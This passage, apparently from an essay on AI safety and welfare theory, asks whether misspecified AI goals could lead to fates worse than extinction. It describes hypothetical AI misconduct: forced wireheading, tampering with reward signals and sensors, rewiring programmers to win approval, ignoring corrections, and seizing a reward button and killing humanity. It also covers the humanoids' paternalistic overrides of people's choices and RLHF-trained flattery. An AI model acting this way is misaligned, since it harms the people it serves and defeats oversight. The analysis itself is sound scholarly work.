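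However, the AI cares only about her answer. If it can erase her memory of the day, a day of agony wouldn't change that answer. It might also be able to make her sincerely approve without changing her mood. Nobody knows which change to a human brain would be simplest, so the argument from contentment makes misery less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Two variants of this goal would probably lead to outcomes worse than extinction. One requires smiles from people who are alive and awake, and ignores everything else about them. Some captives might adapt, but with no way to communicate and no relief from pain, most would probably be better off dead. The other counts statements of approval even when they are forced, and forbids the AI to alter people, so they would live under threat for as long as the AI lasts. If either goal rewards the total number of smiles or statements, the AI also has a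 reason to create as many such people as it can.

If smiles from corpses, severed tissue or unconscious bodies satisfy an AI's goal, the AI has no reason to keep anyone conscious, so the outcome should be about as bad as extinction. A goal that requires people to sincerely approve of their own lives probably leads to something better than death if pleasure is what matters, though on an objective-list theory a life of manufactured contentment might be worth very little.

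Hibbard's later design is closest to this milder group because it aims at lasting satisfaction and gives priority to the least happy people. Its greatest danger to the living comes from the rule he added to protect them, which would require the machine to keep a person alive even if it could not relieve their unhappiness.

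## Forced happiness by stimulating the brain

A goal about people's expressions ignores how they feel. A goal about their brain states seems to correct this, since it refers to what goes on inside them, but in Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI given such a goal uses electrodes to stimulate people's brains.

Forced wireheading could be done with electrodes, a drug or microscopic surgery. Unlike medical stimulation, it is done without consent. A patient in chronic pain who agrees to a brain implant has decided that the stimulation is worth having, and she can ask her doctors to remove it. An AI that maximizes readings of pleasure has no reason to ask people first or to stop when they object.

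AI researchers also use the word "wireheading" for an AI manipulating its own reward signal, which need not involve people. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) mention agents whose only goal is to maximize the reward they expect to receive. Such an agent might seize control of the signal and set it as high as it will go. An AI with a goal about people's brain states could do something similar by tampering with the instruments that read their brains. If false readings satisfy its goal, it has no use for the brains, so it will stimulate people only if its goal is about the brains themselves.

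The goal must also be about human brains in particular. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that an AI that maximizes pleasure of any kind might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that each repeat one maximally pleasant experience. If only human pleasure counts, it might restructure people's brains so that lying still on the ground gives them as much pleasure as possible. A goal of satisfying desires wouldn't help much, because people's desires conflict and even one person's preferences may be inconsistent. It could be easier for the AI to make everyone want to lie on the ground than to build a world that satisfies the desires they already have.

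### Powell's objection to Hibbard

Robin Lee Powell raised this problem with Hibbard in June 2006, after Hibbard had described the stronger version of his design, which models what makes each person happy in the long term. Powell thought the machine would obviously find people's pleasure centres and just leave them on.

Hibbard answered that some happiness isn't drug-induced ecstasy. He cited a review by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci that distinguishes hedonic well-being, roughly pleasure, from eudaimonic well-being, roughly living well. Hibbard's machine would look for expressions of long-term life satisfaction. Powell replied that pleasure centres that never switch off *are* long-term life satisfaction, and that the machine could find the "satisfaction centers" instead.

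Hibbard denied that most people would recognize permanent stimulation of their pleasure centres as satisfaction. He said that the people we call satisfied with their lives are active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy intelligent conversation. He expected the machine to share this understanding and keep relearning it as people changed. Powell would never switch on anyone's pleasure centres permanently, Hibbard argued, so a machine that understood happiness as well as Powell did would have no reason to either.

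Powell wrote that *he* cared "about what people say they want." He had a rich moral system, while the machine had only a reward for making people happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take their objections into account. He thought morality itself grows out of sympathy and liking, shaped by social life, though he was open to giving the machine other motives.

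Hibbard's reply deals with the crudest version of the objection. A man who lies on the floor in bliss doesn't look satisfied with his life, so the machine gets little reward. But the same man might go to work, hug his children and talk cleverly at dinner while an electrode keeps him contented whatever happens. Anyone watching him would see the long-term life satisfaction that Hibbard described. This is close to the failure Hibbard conceded in 2012, but it is much milder than the fate Powell had in mind, since the man still has his family and his job and can still hold a conversation.

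Taking people's objections into account protects them less than it seems to, because they object before the operation and are content after it. Suppose the machine scores a day of protest at −10 and a day of contentment at +10. One day of protest followed by 30 years of contentment comes to about +109,500, so the protest hardly affects the total. Having the machine relearn what satisfaction looks like doesn't solve this either, because some of the people it learns from will be people it has already altered.

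### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that the scenario is incoherent. The title refers to an article in *The New Yorker* by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, but very little of it reaches the brain from the bloodstream, so the drip would have to contain something else. Loosemore also quotes Muehlhauser's version, in which a superintelligence finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars" than to build them a utopia.

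If a person seriously proposed forced brain stimulation as the best route to universal happiness, most of us would question that person's sanity. Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it reaches the same conclusion. The machine also has good reason to doubt itself. It knows that abstract concepts such as happiness have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, that its knowledge and reasoning methods may need revision, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short for lack of resources. When its plan conflicts sharply with the evidence, including what its own programmers tell it, a sensible machine would suspect a mistake.

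The Nanny goes ahead with the drip anyway. Loosemore thinks this is possible only if it treats its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He doubts that any coherent intelligence could tolerate a contradiction as glaring as knowing it was fallible and acting as if it weren't. He imagines the programmers explaining to the Nanny that the drip results from a design error, and the story works only if the Nanny replies that it doesn't care.

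Engineers could also add code that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check with the programmers before acting would operate on them before checking. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the longer version of his paper, he traces the problem to a hidden assumption that efficiency outranks every other instruction, and he notes that engineers could rank it lower. Yudkowsky's warning applies only to an AI that seeks future approval, but an AI that needs permission before it acts can still fail if it doesn't recognize every act that needs permission.

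### The design Loosemore prefers

Loosemore blames these stories on a type of machine he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as separate symbols that each stand for something in the world and combines them into statements with some degree of truth. Its goals are statements too, and it picks the actions with the highest expected score.

Loosemore prefers what he calls swarm relaxation. Each element of such a system has its own machinery and may mean nothing by itself. The elements keep adjusting to one another until the system satisfies many weak constraints as well as it can. A weak constraint is a consideration that favors some outcome without being absolute. Motivation works the same way, so no single line of code determines the system's goals. Loosemore says that nobody has built a logical AI with anything like human-level general intelligence, whereas people, of whom there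 are about seven billion, are already swarm relaxation intelligences.

To see how this might stop the drip, suppose an AI judges each plan by 50 considerations, such as whether people feel pleasure, whether they agreed to the plan and whether they can see their friends. A plan gains 1 point for each consideration it satisfies and loses 1 for each it violates. The drip satisfies the one about pleasure and violates the other 49, so it scores −48 and the AI rejects it. But if the points for pleasure rise in proportion to the amount of pleasure, and the drip supplies a thousand times the usual amount, it scores 1,000 − 49, or +951. The design therefore protects people only if no single consideration can outweigh the rest.

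Loosemore ends with the hopeful prediction that even a badly designed logical AI would notice its own contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system, with its checking code as secure as possible.

### An AI that understands and carries on

The usual reply is that Loosemore confuses the AI's beliefs with its goals. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of his essay, one reader agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser relies on it. The AI in their stories understands the protests and changes its beliefs. It learns that people are very unhappy a few seconds before it forces them to be happy, and that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. This has little effect on what it does, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers want.

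Another reader makes the point with an unambiguous goal. The AI must make human brain chemistry resemble a state found in its training data as closely as possible. It will accept advice on how to do this, but arguments about true happiness or human rights don't show that it has misread its goal, because the goal is about chemistry.

People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. Sexual desire exists because it led to children, but people who understand this still use contraception and feel no contradiction.

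Loosemore replied that he had coined the phrase to describe exactly this behaviour, in which an AI sticks to the literal wording of its goal despite massive evidence that its plan conflicts with the goal. He reported that Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose work he had criticized, readily accepted that the types of AI they were discussing implied the doctrine. Loosemore conceded that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the crazy behaviour, but said an AI built on them would act foolishly throughout its development and never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity.

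Whether Loosemore's argument holds depends on how the engineers specify the goal. If they tell the AI to make people happy and leave it to work out what that means, everything it knows about happiness is relevant, and a plan that horrifies everyone is strong evidence that it has misread the goal. If they instead define the goal as a certain level of activity in a certain part of the brain, the AI can know without contradiction that people hate the plan and that the plan achieves the goal. Forced wireheading normally comes from the second kind of goal, so the charge of incoherence usually doesn't apply to it.

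His concession doesn't make such an AI harmless either. Like the weak smile-counter, a weak AI with a brain-state goal has to please people by ordinary means, so it looks sensible. It can still plan sensibly about physics, money and engineering, which is what it would need to do to become powerful. It also has no motive to rebuild itself as Loosemore predicts, because it can foresee that the redesigned version would care about consent and friendship and so produce less of the brain activity it is after.

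Still, the reply shows only that such an AI could exist. A third participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* complains that people treat stable goals as a universal truth about AI, when whether goals are stable depends on the design. Loosemore's paper usefully describes a kind of mind in which no single goal automatically overrides the others. The most capable AI systems now use neural networks, which he counted as closer to his preferred design than to logical AI. That supports his forecast about architecture, but engineers can still train a neural network to maximize a single score.

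### Nozick's machine

If an AI wireheaded everyone, would they be worse off than dead? Philosophers have argued about a related case since 1974, when Robert Nozick described his experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which you connect for the rest of your life rather than for two years at a time, as in the 1974 version. Inside the machine, you might seem to write a great poem, or to love someone and be loved in return, and you won't remember having chosen to connect. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines, and everybody else may use one too, so nobody needs you to stay behind.

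Most people say they would refuse to enter the machine, and many philosophers have taken this to refute hedonism. They argue that if only pleasure and pain mattered to how well a life goes, the machine would be the obvious choice, so contact with reality must matter as well.

An AI's captives would be worse off than the users of Nozick's experience machine. They haven't consented, the AI isn't friendly, and they may feel one sensation for the rest of their lives instead of having many different adventures. But Nozick argues only that a life in the machine is less good than a real one with less pleasure, and a less good life can still be far better than death. He told readers not to compare the machine with a life of torture, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes plugging in as reasonable for someone with chronic pain or depression.

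### Reversing the offer

People may also refuse the machine for reasons other than a preference for reality, such as status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives the example of students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. When offered a swap, only about 10% accepted. In another study, two groups of electricity customers with different service were shown six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% preferred the combination they already had, and 6% preferred the one the other group had.

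To test for this bias, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's offer. He told 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three versions of the real life they would return to. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested Nozick's own scenario and several new ones on first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand.

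| Question | Who asked it | Students asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you plug in, on Nozick's 1974 terms? | Weijers | 79 | 84% chose reality |
| You are in a machine and know nothing about your real life. Would you leave? | De Brigard | About 24 | 54% chose reality |
| In reality you are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Would you leave? | De Brigard | About 24 | 50% chose reality |
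| In reality you are in a maximum-security prison. Would you leave? | De Brigard | 24 | 13% chose reality |
| A stranger has spent half his life in a machine. Should he go in for good? | Weijers | 77 | 55% chose the machine |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the 13% to show how far support for reality drops when researchers reverse the offer, but that figure comes from the prison version. A fairer comparison is between 84% and 54%, which is still a large drop, although the two groups were small and lived in different countries.

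Weijers designed the question about a stranger to reduce status quo bias, since people are less attached to a stranger's way of life and this stranger is equally used to life inside and outside the machine. In an earlier round, 60% of 124 students sent the stranger into the machine when he had already spent half his life there, and 48% of 93 did so when he hadn't. Status quo bias may explain the 12-point difference, but it could also be chance. Weijers concludes that his least biased scenario provides no strong evidence for or against the view that only our experiences matter to our well-being.

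Attachment to other people may explain some of these answers. Leaving De Brigard's machine means losing everybody you know. In a similar version, 59% of his participants preferred to stay, and the figure rose to 71% when another researcher, Smith, put more emphasis on having to start a new life. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) gives risk aversion as another possible explanation.

Some participants also break the rules of the thought experiment. Of Weijers's students who refused to plug in, 34% gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as the machine breaking down. Some said they had responsibilities to others. Philosophers did no better in a study by Guido Löhr, in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of laypeople.

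These experiments weaken Nozick's argument against hedonism, but they are weak evidence about captives of an AI, because none of the questions offered death as the alternative and nobody in them was forced. They do suggest that a person who has been in the machine for years might refuse to leave, though this wouldn't show that her life was good, since she might refuse out of habit.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven studied a case closer to wireheading. When they replaced the experience machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The man with the electrode who still goes to work is in much the same position as someone who takes the pill, except that he was not asked whether he wanted the electrode.

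### The case that the outcome is good

A hedonist can accept all of this and conclude that successful wireheading would be wonderful for the people who undergo it. If pleasure is what makes a life go well, and the AI produces as much pleasure as a brain can hold, its captives have better lives than anyone alive today. Fifty years at +1, the value of an excellent year, would be far better for each of them than death. A hedonist might still blame the AI for forcing this on people, or object that it could have produced more pleasure in some other way, but neither complaint implies that the captives' lives are bad.

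Critics of hedonism often respond by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same. In Shelly Kagan's example, one businessman has a loving family and the respect of his colleagues, while another only believes he has them, because everyone is deceiving him for personal gain. Most people think the first life is better. When Richard Rowland tested a similar comparison, over 90% chose the life in touch with reality, but he didn't offer the answer that the two were equally good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people are judging which life does more for the world, not which is better for the person. Someone who isn't completely certain of hedonism also has a reason to pick the real life, because it has just as much pleasure and might be better.

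Another objection is that wireheading takes away a person's autonomy without her consent. On an objective-list theory, this can make her life worse than death only if the list counts captivity or violation as an evil. It also matters whether that evil happens once or continues. Suppose her pleasure is worth +0.5 a year. If the operation is a single wrong worth −20, the pleasure makes up for it after 40 years. If captivity is instead worth −0.6 a year, the total value of her life falls by 0.1 every year.

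A desire theorist's verdict depends largely on whether the woman's old wish to be left alone still counts after the AI has replaced it. The verdict may also vary between captives, because people differ in what they wanted beforehand. A minority of Weijers's students, for example, would have chosen the machine.

An alteration this severe might also destroy the person. The philosophers Ben Bramble and Christopher Belshaw worry that even the experience machine could replace its user with somebody else. If an AI's electrodes do that, the blissful mind in the woman's body is somebody new. The original woman has died, so her fate is no worse than death.

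### Wanting without liking

So far the stimulation has produced real pleasure. But the AI acts on whatever its engineers defined as pleasure, and they could easily choose the wrong thing. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish liking, the pleasure itself, from wanting, the pull that makes an animal go after something. The two usually occur together, because animals mostly want what they enjoy, but they depend on partly separate brain systems, and researchers can change one without the other.

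Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can watch for signs of liking. When Berridge's group destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

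Muehlhauser and Helm report the same group's view that a sensation becomes pleasant only when small brain areas called hedonic hotspots, in the ventral pallidum and elsewhere, add a "pleasure gloss" to it. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute desire to the dopamine system. An AI that maximizes activity in the hotspots might therefore produce bliss, while one that maximizes dopamine might produce craving.

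Berridge and his colleagues discuss two human cases that suggest what this might be like. In one, from the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a young man known as B-19 a button that stimulated his brain through an electrode. B-19 pressed it more than a thousand times in a session of about three hours, and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath thought B-19 was feeling intense pleasure. Berridge doubts this, because the reports describe sexual arousal and an urge to press again but contain little evidence that the stimulation itself felt good.

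The other patient was a woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and wore a sore into the finger she used to turn the dial. She described erotic feelings mixed with anxiety. Several times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, and each time she soon demanded it back.

These are only two people, and others have interpreted their behaviour differently. But the cases undermine an obvious test of whether wireheading feels good, which is whether people want it to continue, because B-19 would have stayed plugged in just as surely as someone in ecstasy.

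Marcus's dopamine drip may therefore be a poor picture of happiness. Loosemore remarks in passing, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, that the story assumes a continuous flood of dopamine generates eternal happiness. Engineers could easily make the same assumption. Dopamine is a fairly good proxy for pleasure in ordinary life, because people usually pursue things they enjoy. But if an AI drove dopamine as high as it could, far beyond ordinary levels, dopamine might no longer correspond to pleasure at all.

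### Which errors make it worse than death

The engineers could make mistakes other than using dopamine to measure happiness. They might measure pleasure correctly but forget to subtract pain, in which case the AI could leave a captive feeling both. Or they might measure happiness by brain activity that continues when a person is unconscious. The table lists the likely results of stimulation that lasts for the rest of a person's life.

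| What the stimulation produces | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense, lasting pleasure | Far better than death | Better if only present desires count; possibly worse if old ones do | Better, unless captivity is an evil that outweighs the pleasure |
| Craving with little pleasure | Worse if the craving is distressing | Worse if she craves what she can't have | Probably worse if it is distressing |
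| Pleasure together with severe pain | Worse if the pain outweighs the pleasure | Worse if her wish for the pain to stop outweighs the rest | Probably worse if the pain outweighs the pleasure |
| Brain activity without consciousness | Equal to death | Equal to death, unless old desires count | About equal to death |

Craving need not be agonizing. If someone wants only the next pulse of stimulation and the AI provides it every second, her desire is constantly satisfied, and a desire theorist might even rate her life highly. Craving becomes distressing when she can't get what she craves, or when nothing she gets relieves it. Nobody knows whether this would happen over decades of stimulation at the highest level a brain can sustain.

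Forced wireheading that accurately tracks happiness is worse than death only on theories that give great weight to continuing captivity or to desires the person no longer has. But if the AI's measure of happiness is wrong in a way that leaves people in distress, the main theories of welfare mostly agree that the outcome is worse than death. Hedonists therefore have the most reason to worry about the neuroscience. If a year of bliss is worth +1 and a year of distressing craving is worth −3, the expected value for a captive is negative once the chance of craving exceeds 25%. If a year of craving is worth −9, the threshold is 10%.

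Engineers could reduce that chance by asking volunteers how the stimulation feels, instead of watching whether they seek more of it. But volunteers can only describe levels of stimulation that someone has tried, and the AI might go beyond those levels to get the highest reading it could.

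## People kept alive because the goal counts their survival

An AI that maximizes happiness also needs a rule for scoring people who die. Hibbard warned in 2001, and on a slide for a talk titled *What is This Thing Called Love?*, that killing unhappy people raises the average if the dead are no longer counted. In 2005 he proposed continuing to count them at the lowest possible score, and he repeated the proposal in a 2006 letter to Yudkowsky.

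Suppose happiness runs from −10 to 10, and three people score −8, 2 and 6.

| What the AI does | Average if the dead drop out | Average if the dead count as −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone as they are | 0 | 0 |
| Kills the person at −8 | 4 | −0.67 |
| Kills the people at −8 and 2 | 6 | −4.67 |
| Raises the person at −8 to 3 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

If the average leaves out the dead, the AI can raise it more by killing the unhappiest person than by bringing his score up to 3, and more still by killing two people. If the dead count as −10, every killing lowers the average, so the remedy works as Hibbard intended.

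The drawback is that no life can score worse than death, so the AI would never let a suffering person die. If the man at −8 fell to −9.9, his death would still lower the average by about 0.03.

If the engineers chose another score for the dead, the AI would start killing again. With a score of 0, which health economists use, the AI would gain by killing anyone it expected to stay below 0, whether or not that person wanted to live. Outsiders tend to misjudge the lives of locked-in patients, and an AI that made the same mistake would kill many people who wanted to live. Hibbard's −10 errs in the other direction by keeping alive people who would be better off dead. That may be the safer error while the AI's measurements are doubtful, because people who are still alive might be rescued.

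The rule fits badly with the 2005 design's priority for the least happy people, a principle Hibbard took from the philosopher John Rawls. He worried that people whom nothing could console might then take up all of the machine's attention. But by his own rule the dead are the least happy people of all, and nothing can help them. If the machine aimed only to raise the lowest score, that score would stay at −10 after the first death, whatever the machine did. In his 2006 letter, Hibbard suggests averaging people's happiness and giving extra weight to unhappiness, which avoids this problem.

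Hibbard's AI would also treat people better than a ban on dying alone would suggest. Keeping the man at −8 alive adds 0.67 to the average, while raising him to 8 adds 5.33. The AI therefore gains eight times as much from making him happy as from keeping him alive, so the rule cannot produce lasting misery by itself.

Something else has to go wrong for that to happen. The AI might mismeasure happiness and give a score of 8 to a woman in constant, distressing craving. Or it might be unable to raise a man's score, perhaps because the engineers have forbidden it to alter brains and nothing else relieves his depression. In both cases, because of the rule about the dead, the person can't escape even by dying. The remaining possibility is that the goal doesn't include happiness at all.

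### Williamson's humanoids

The classic story about machines that protect people too well is Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947. Robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer to do everything for everyone. They follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Their inventor, Sledge, gave them this directive after weapons based on one of his discoveries had wiped out most life on his home planet. He wanted machines that nobody could use for war or crime.

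The humanoids take over without violence. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, goes bankrupt because nobody wants his stock any more. His wife Aurora is no longer allowed to cook, because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. The humanoids take away her sewing needles, her car and her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. They also take her sweets, because "the slightest degree of overweight reduces life-expectancy". Underhill can't open a window or turn on a bath tap in his own house. Suicide contradicts the Prime Directive, so the humanoids keep anything lethal out of reach.

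Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, points out that the Prime Directive of Williamson's humanoids is much the same as Asimov's laws, although Asimov's robots make human life better. He attributes the difference partly to politics, because both kinds of robot resemble a government that runs the economy, which Asimov's stories present as desirable and Williamson's as a threat. Stoddard also observes that the humanoids' duty to protect people overrides their duty to obey them. Asimov ranked his first two laws in the same order, so their wording would not stop his robots from behaving like Williamson's.

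An AI that ranks safety above everything else will forbid far more than one that merely values safety highly. Suppose a year of home cooking has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a woman who would otherwise live another 40 years. On average, that risk shortens her life by 21 minutes. Anyone who enjoys cooking would accept that, but the humanoids would forbid the cooking however much she enjoyed it.

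The Prime Directive is not a pure survival goal, though, because the humanoids tell Underhill that they exist to increase "the happiness and safety of mankind". They use brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis on people whom safety makes miserable. One man who set out to kill Sledge lies in bed after his operation, grinning and whispering that he likes the humanoids. At the end of the story, they operate on Sledge too. They remove his memory of inventing them and tell Underhill that they removed a brain tumour. Sledge is left admiring whoever designed such wonderful machines. In Williamson's longer version, *The Humanoids* (1949), people who stay unhappy receive a drug called Euphoride, the name that Yudkowsky used for his imaginary drug in 2003.

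An AI that cared only about keeping people alive would have no reason to make them happier, except to stop them from harming themselves or interfering with it.

Sledge once toured his planet to find out why people hated him, and found futility, which he considered "something worse than war and crime and want and death". People had no work, most active sports were too dangerous, and the humanoids could answer any question a scholar might study. On the planet where Underhill lives, Underhill's daughter Gay gives up the violin because she could never play as well as the humanoids.

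These are real losses, but they probably don't make most people's lives worse than death. The humanoids' captives are healthy and well fed, and the Underhills, at least, still live together. A hedonist would say that a dull life with good food is worth living, and that Sledge is better off after his operation than before it. On an objective-list theory, the answer again depends on how bad captivity is. The clearest exceptions are people whose strongest desires the humanoids frustrate, such as the man who crossed the lava. Sledge's verdict is easier to accept as a comparison with the future humanity has lost than with death. Williamson's world is closer to Bostrom's false utopia than to an outcome worse than extinction.

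### Confinement, sedation and storage

The humanoids' captives are comfortable largely because the humanoids must prevent "harm", which includes pain and illness as well as death. An AI whose only goal is that nobody now alive should die could not meet that goal with substitutes, because it is about particular people. But the AI would have no reason to care what those people's lives are like.

A weak AI with this goal would treat people fairly well. To keep a woman alive for decades, it would have to feed her, treat her illnesses and give her some company, since lonely and depressed people tend to die younger. A strong AI could leave her lonely and repair her heart whenever the loneliness damaged it. Survival, like smiling, is therefore a proxy for welfare that a strong AI could secure without making people's lives good.

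The AI could confine people, sedate them or put them into suspended animation, in which the body's processes almost stop. Nobody can yet keep a person in suspended animation for years and then revive them.

| Method | Is she conscious? | What it is like for her | Compared with death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable confinement | Yes | Safe, bored and powerless | Probably better for most people |
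| A bare cell, with treatment only for what might kill her | Yes | Lonely, frightened and perhaps in pain | Probably worse if it never ends |
| Light sedation | Partly | Calm and dull, or confused and afraid | Better or worse, depending on her mood |
| Paralysis without enough sedation | Yes | Helpless and perhaps terrified | Probably worse if it never ends |
| Deep sedation without dreams | No | Nothing | About the same |
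| Suspended animation | No | Nothing | About the same |

Sedation is the riskiest of these to judge from outside, because a paralysed person who is awake may look just like one who is deeply asleep. Surgical patients occasionally wake during an operation while a drug keeps their muscles still. Anaesthetists try hard to prevent this and can put the patient back under. An AI that checks only whether people are alive might never detect that someone is awake, and would have no reason to act if it did.

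Dreamless storage could hardly be worse for someone than death, whatever one thinks is bad about death. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist when it comes. McMahan argues in *Death and the Value of Life* that the most influential arguments of this kind fail and that death can be bad for the person who dies. A common explanation is that death deprives her of the good life she would otherwise have had, and storage does the same for as long as it lasts. Storage would therefore be bad for her for much the same reason as death, unless Epicurus was right and neither is bad for her.

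A desire theorist might make an exception for someone who would rather be dead than have a machine preserve her body. If that wish still counts while she is unconscious, keeping her body alive frustrates it, which death would not do. But one frustrated wish is far less bad than years of conscious misery.

In the formula for comparing a future with extinction, stored people have a welfare of 0 per year, so the number of people and the length of storage don't affect the total. Storage can differ from extinction only through the chance of rescue and any value in not being killed. If 8 billion stored people have a 1% chance of waking to 50 years at +0.8, the expected gain is 3.2 billion healthy years. Storage is then slightly better than extinction, unless whoever wakes them intends to do something terrible to them.

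A capable AI whose goal counts only people's survival would probably keep them in suspended animation. They couldn't fall downstairs, choke or join a revolt. They would also age little and use little energy, which matters if the AI wants to keep them alive for as long as the universe can supply power. Protection from misery would be a side effect, much as an AI that counts smiles might keep its captives unconscious to save energy.

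Whether people are protected from suffering depends on what the AI counts as being alive. If people with stopped hearts don't count, the AI might keep them under deep sedation instead, which is no worse for them. If it requires an active brain, they might dream, and nightmares would satisfy the goal as well as pleasant dreams. As with smiles, the worst fix would be a rule that people must be awake. Engineers might add this rule if they foresaw that the AI would otherwise keep everyone asleep.

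### Losing the ability to die

Preventing a suicide today usually helps the person greatly, because despair often passes and the people who intervene also try to relieve its cause. An AI with the goal of keeping people alive would prevent the death but might do nothing about the despair.

Suppose an AI keeps 8 billion people awake for 50 years. Life is tolerable for 90% of them, worth +0.2 healthy years per year, and terrible for the other 10%, at −3. Each tolerable life adds up to +10 and each terrible one to −150, so the average is −6 and the total is −48 billion healthy years. On the total view, this is worse than extinction.

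Now suppose the AI treats people as before but lets them die if they choose to, and those with terrible lives do so after a year. Each of their lives then adds up to −3 instead of −150. The average rises to +8.7 and the total to about +70 billion, which is better than extinction on the total view. On the strictest suffering-focused view, this outcome is still worse than extinction because people still suffer.

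People's choices to live or die would not always match how good their remaining lives would be. Some people in misery would stay alive out of fear, hope or concern for their families. Others might die during a terrible year that would have been followed by 20 good ones. Even so, being able to die would limit how long the worst lives last, and a survival goal removes that limit. Losing it matters most when the AI is secure, since no one else is likely to end the captivity.

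A survival goal can therefore lead to an outcome worse than extinction only if it leaves out both how people feel and whether they want to go on living. If the goal includes relief from pain and distress, the AI has a reason to provide it, as the humanoids do. If people's wish to die counts, those in the worst condition can die. The AI must also have some reason to keep people conscious, since otherwise it could store them unconscious. And on the total view, enough of them must be miserable to outweigh those whose lives are still worth living.

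The same reasoning applies when engineers add a ban on deaths to some other goal. Without the ban, an AI whose goal is to make molecular smiley faces would kill everyone. With it, the AI would probably store people and use everything else for smiley faces, which is no worse than extinction and may be slightly better. But an AI whose goal is to make awake people smile already has a reason to keep many people alive. The ban would make it keep the rest alive too, including those in too much pain to be useful to it.

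A right to refuse protection would work only if it ranked above the survival goal and the AI could not change the minds of the people who might use it. In *The Humanoids*, rebels plan to add a rule that the humanoids cannot defend anyone except at his own command or restrain him against his will. Sledge had already given himself a similar exemption by ordering the humanoids not to interfere with his freedom or touch him unless he asked. The order ranked below the Prime Directive, so they ignored it when he tried to change the directive. Years later they ignored it again to stop him from destroying their central brain, then respected it as he lay dying on the floor. He gave it up so that they would help him, and after the operation he did not want it back.

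## Whether training gives AI systems goals of this kind

In the stories so far, somebody gives the AI its goal. Sledge writes a Prime Directive, and Bostrom's engineers tell their machine to make people smile. Developers of today's leading AI systems instead train a neural network until it behaves roughly as they want, and any goals it has are a product of that training. So premise 1, that an AI acquires a goal that refers to people, depends on what goals training produces.

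### Training on human ratings

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. Next, the model writes several answers to a prompt, people say which they prefer, and a second network learns to predict those preferences so that it can rate many more answers than people could. Developers use these ratings to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. But raters can judge only what they see, so their approval is a proxy for a good answer. If a false answer looks better to them than a true one, or a compliment pleases them more than a criticism, training pushes the model towards the false answer or the compliment.

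Hibbard's machine would have kept receiving rewards for as long as it ran. A chatbot normally receives them only during training, not when it talks to the public. Whether it wants approval at that point depends on the lasting effects of its training.

### What a smile button would teach

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised this question in 2022 with an example close to Hibbard's. A person trains a large neural network that acts in the real world, watching it through a webcam and pressing a reward button whenever it makes them smile, until it is generally intelligent. Turner asked what goals the network would have by then.

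A common view is that an AI trained with rewards would want the reward itself, so it would kill people and press its reward button forever. In *Reward button alignment*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers getting useful work from such an AI by offering to press the button in return. He calls this a terrible plan, because the AI would want to seize the button and wipe out humanity so that nobody could switch it off. Once it could press the button itself, it would have no use for people, just as a paperclip maximizer has none.

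Others answer, as Bostrom did, that the AI paralyses your face into a smile. Turner thought the murder story improbable and the paralysed face highly speculative. In his view, pressing the button strengthens the computations that came just before it. If the AI told a joke because a person was nearby, pressing the button makes it more likely to joke near people. After enough training, it may have many such habits, each tied to a type of situation, without caring about smiles or reward above all else. Turner expected that something would probably go wrong, though he didn't know what, and he could imagine outcomes that were bad but not horrible.

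Critics replied that training favours compact solutions, so it should produce one general problem-solver with a short list of goals rather than thousands of separate habits, which take up more of a network. One critic guessed that human values come from perhaps a few dozen simple drives, and that an AI might have even fewer. In this critic's view, the AI could end up aiming at smiles, or at anything equally simple that nearly always accompanied reward during training.

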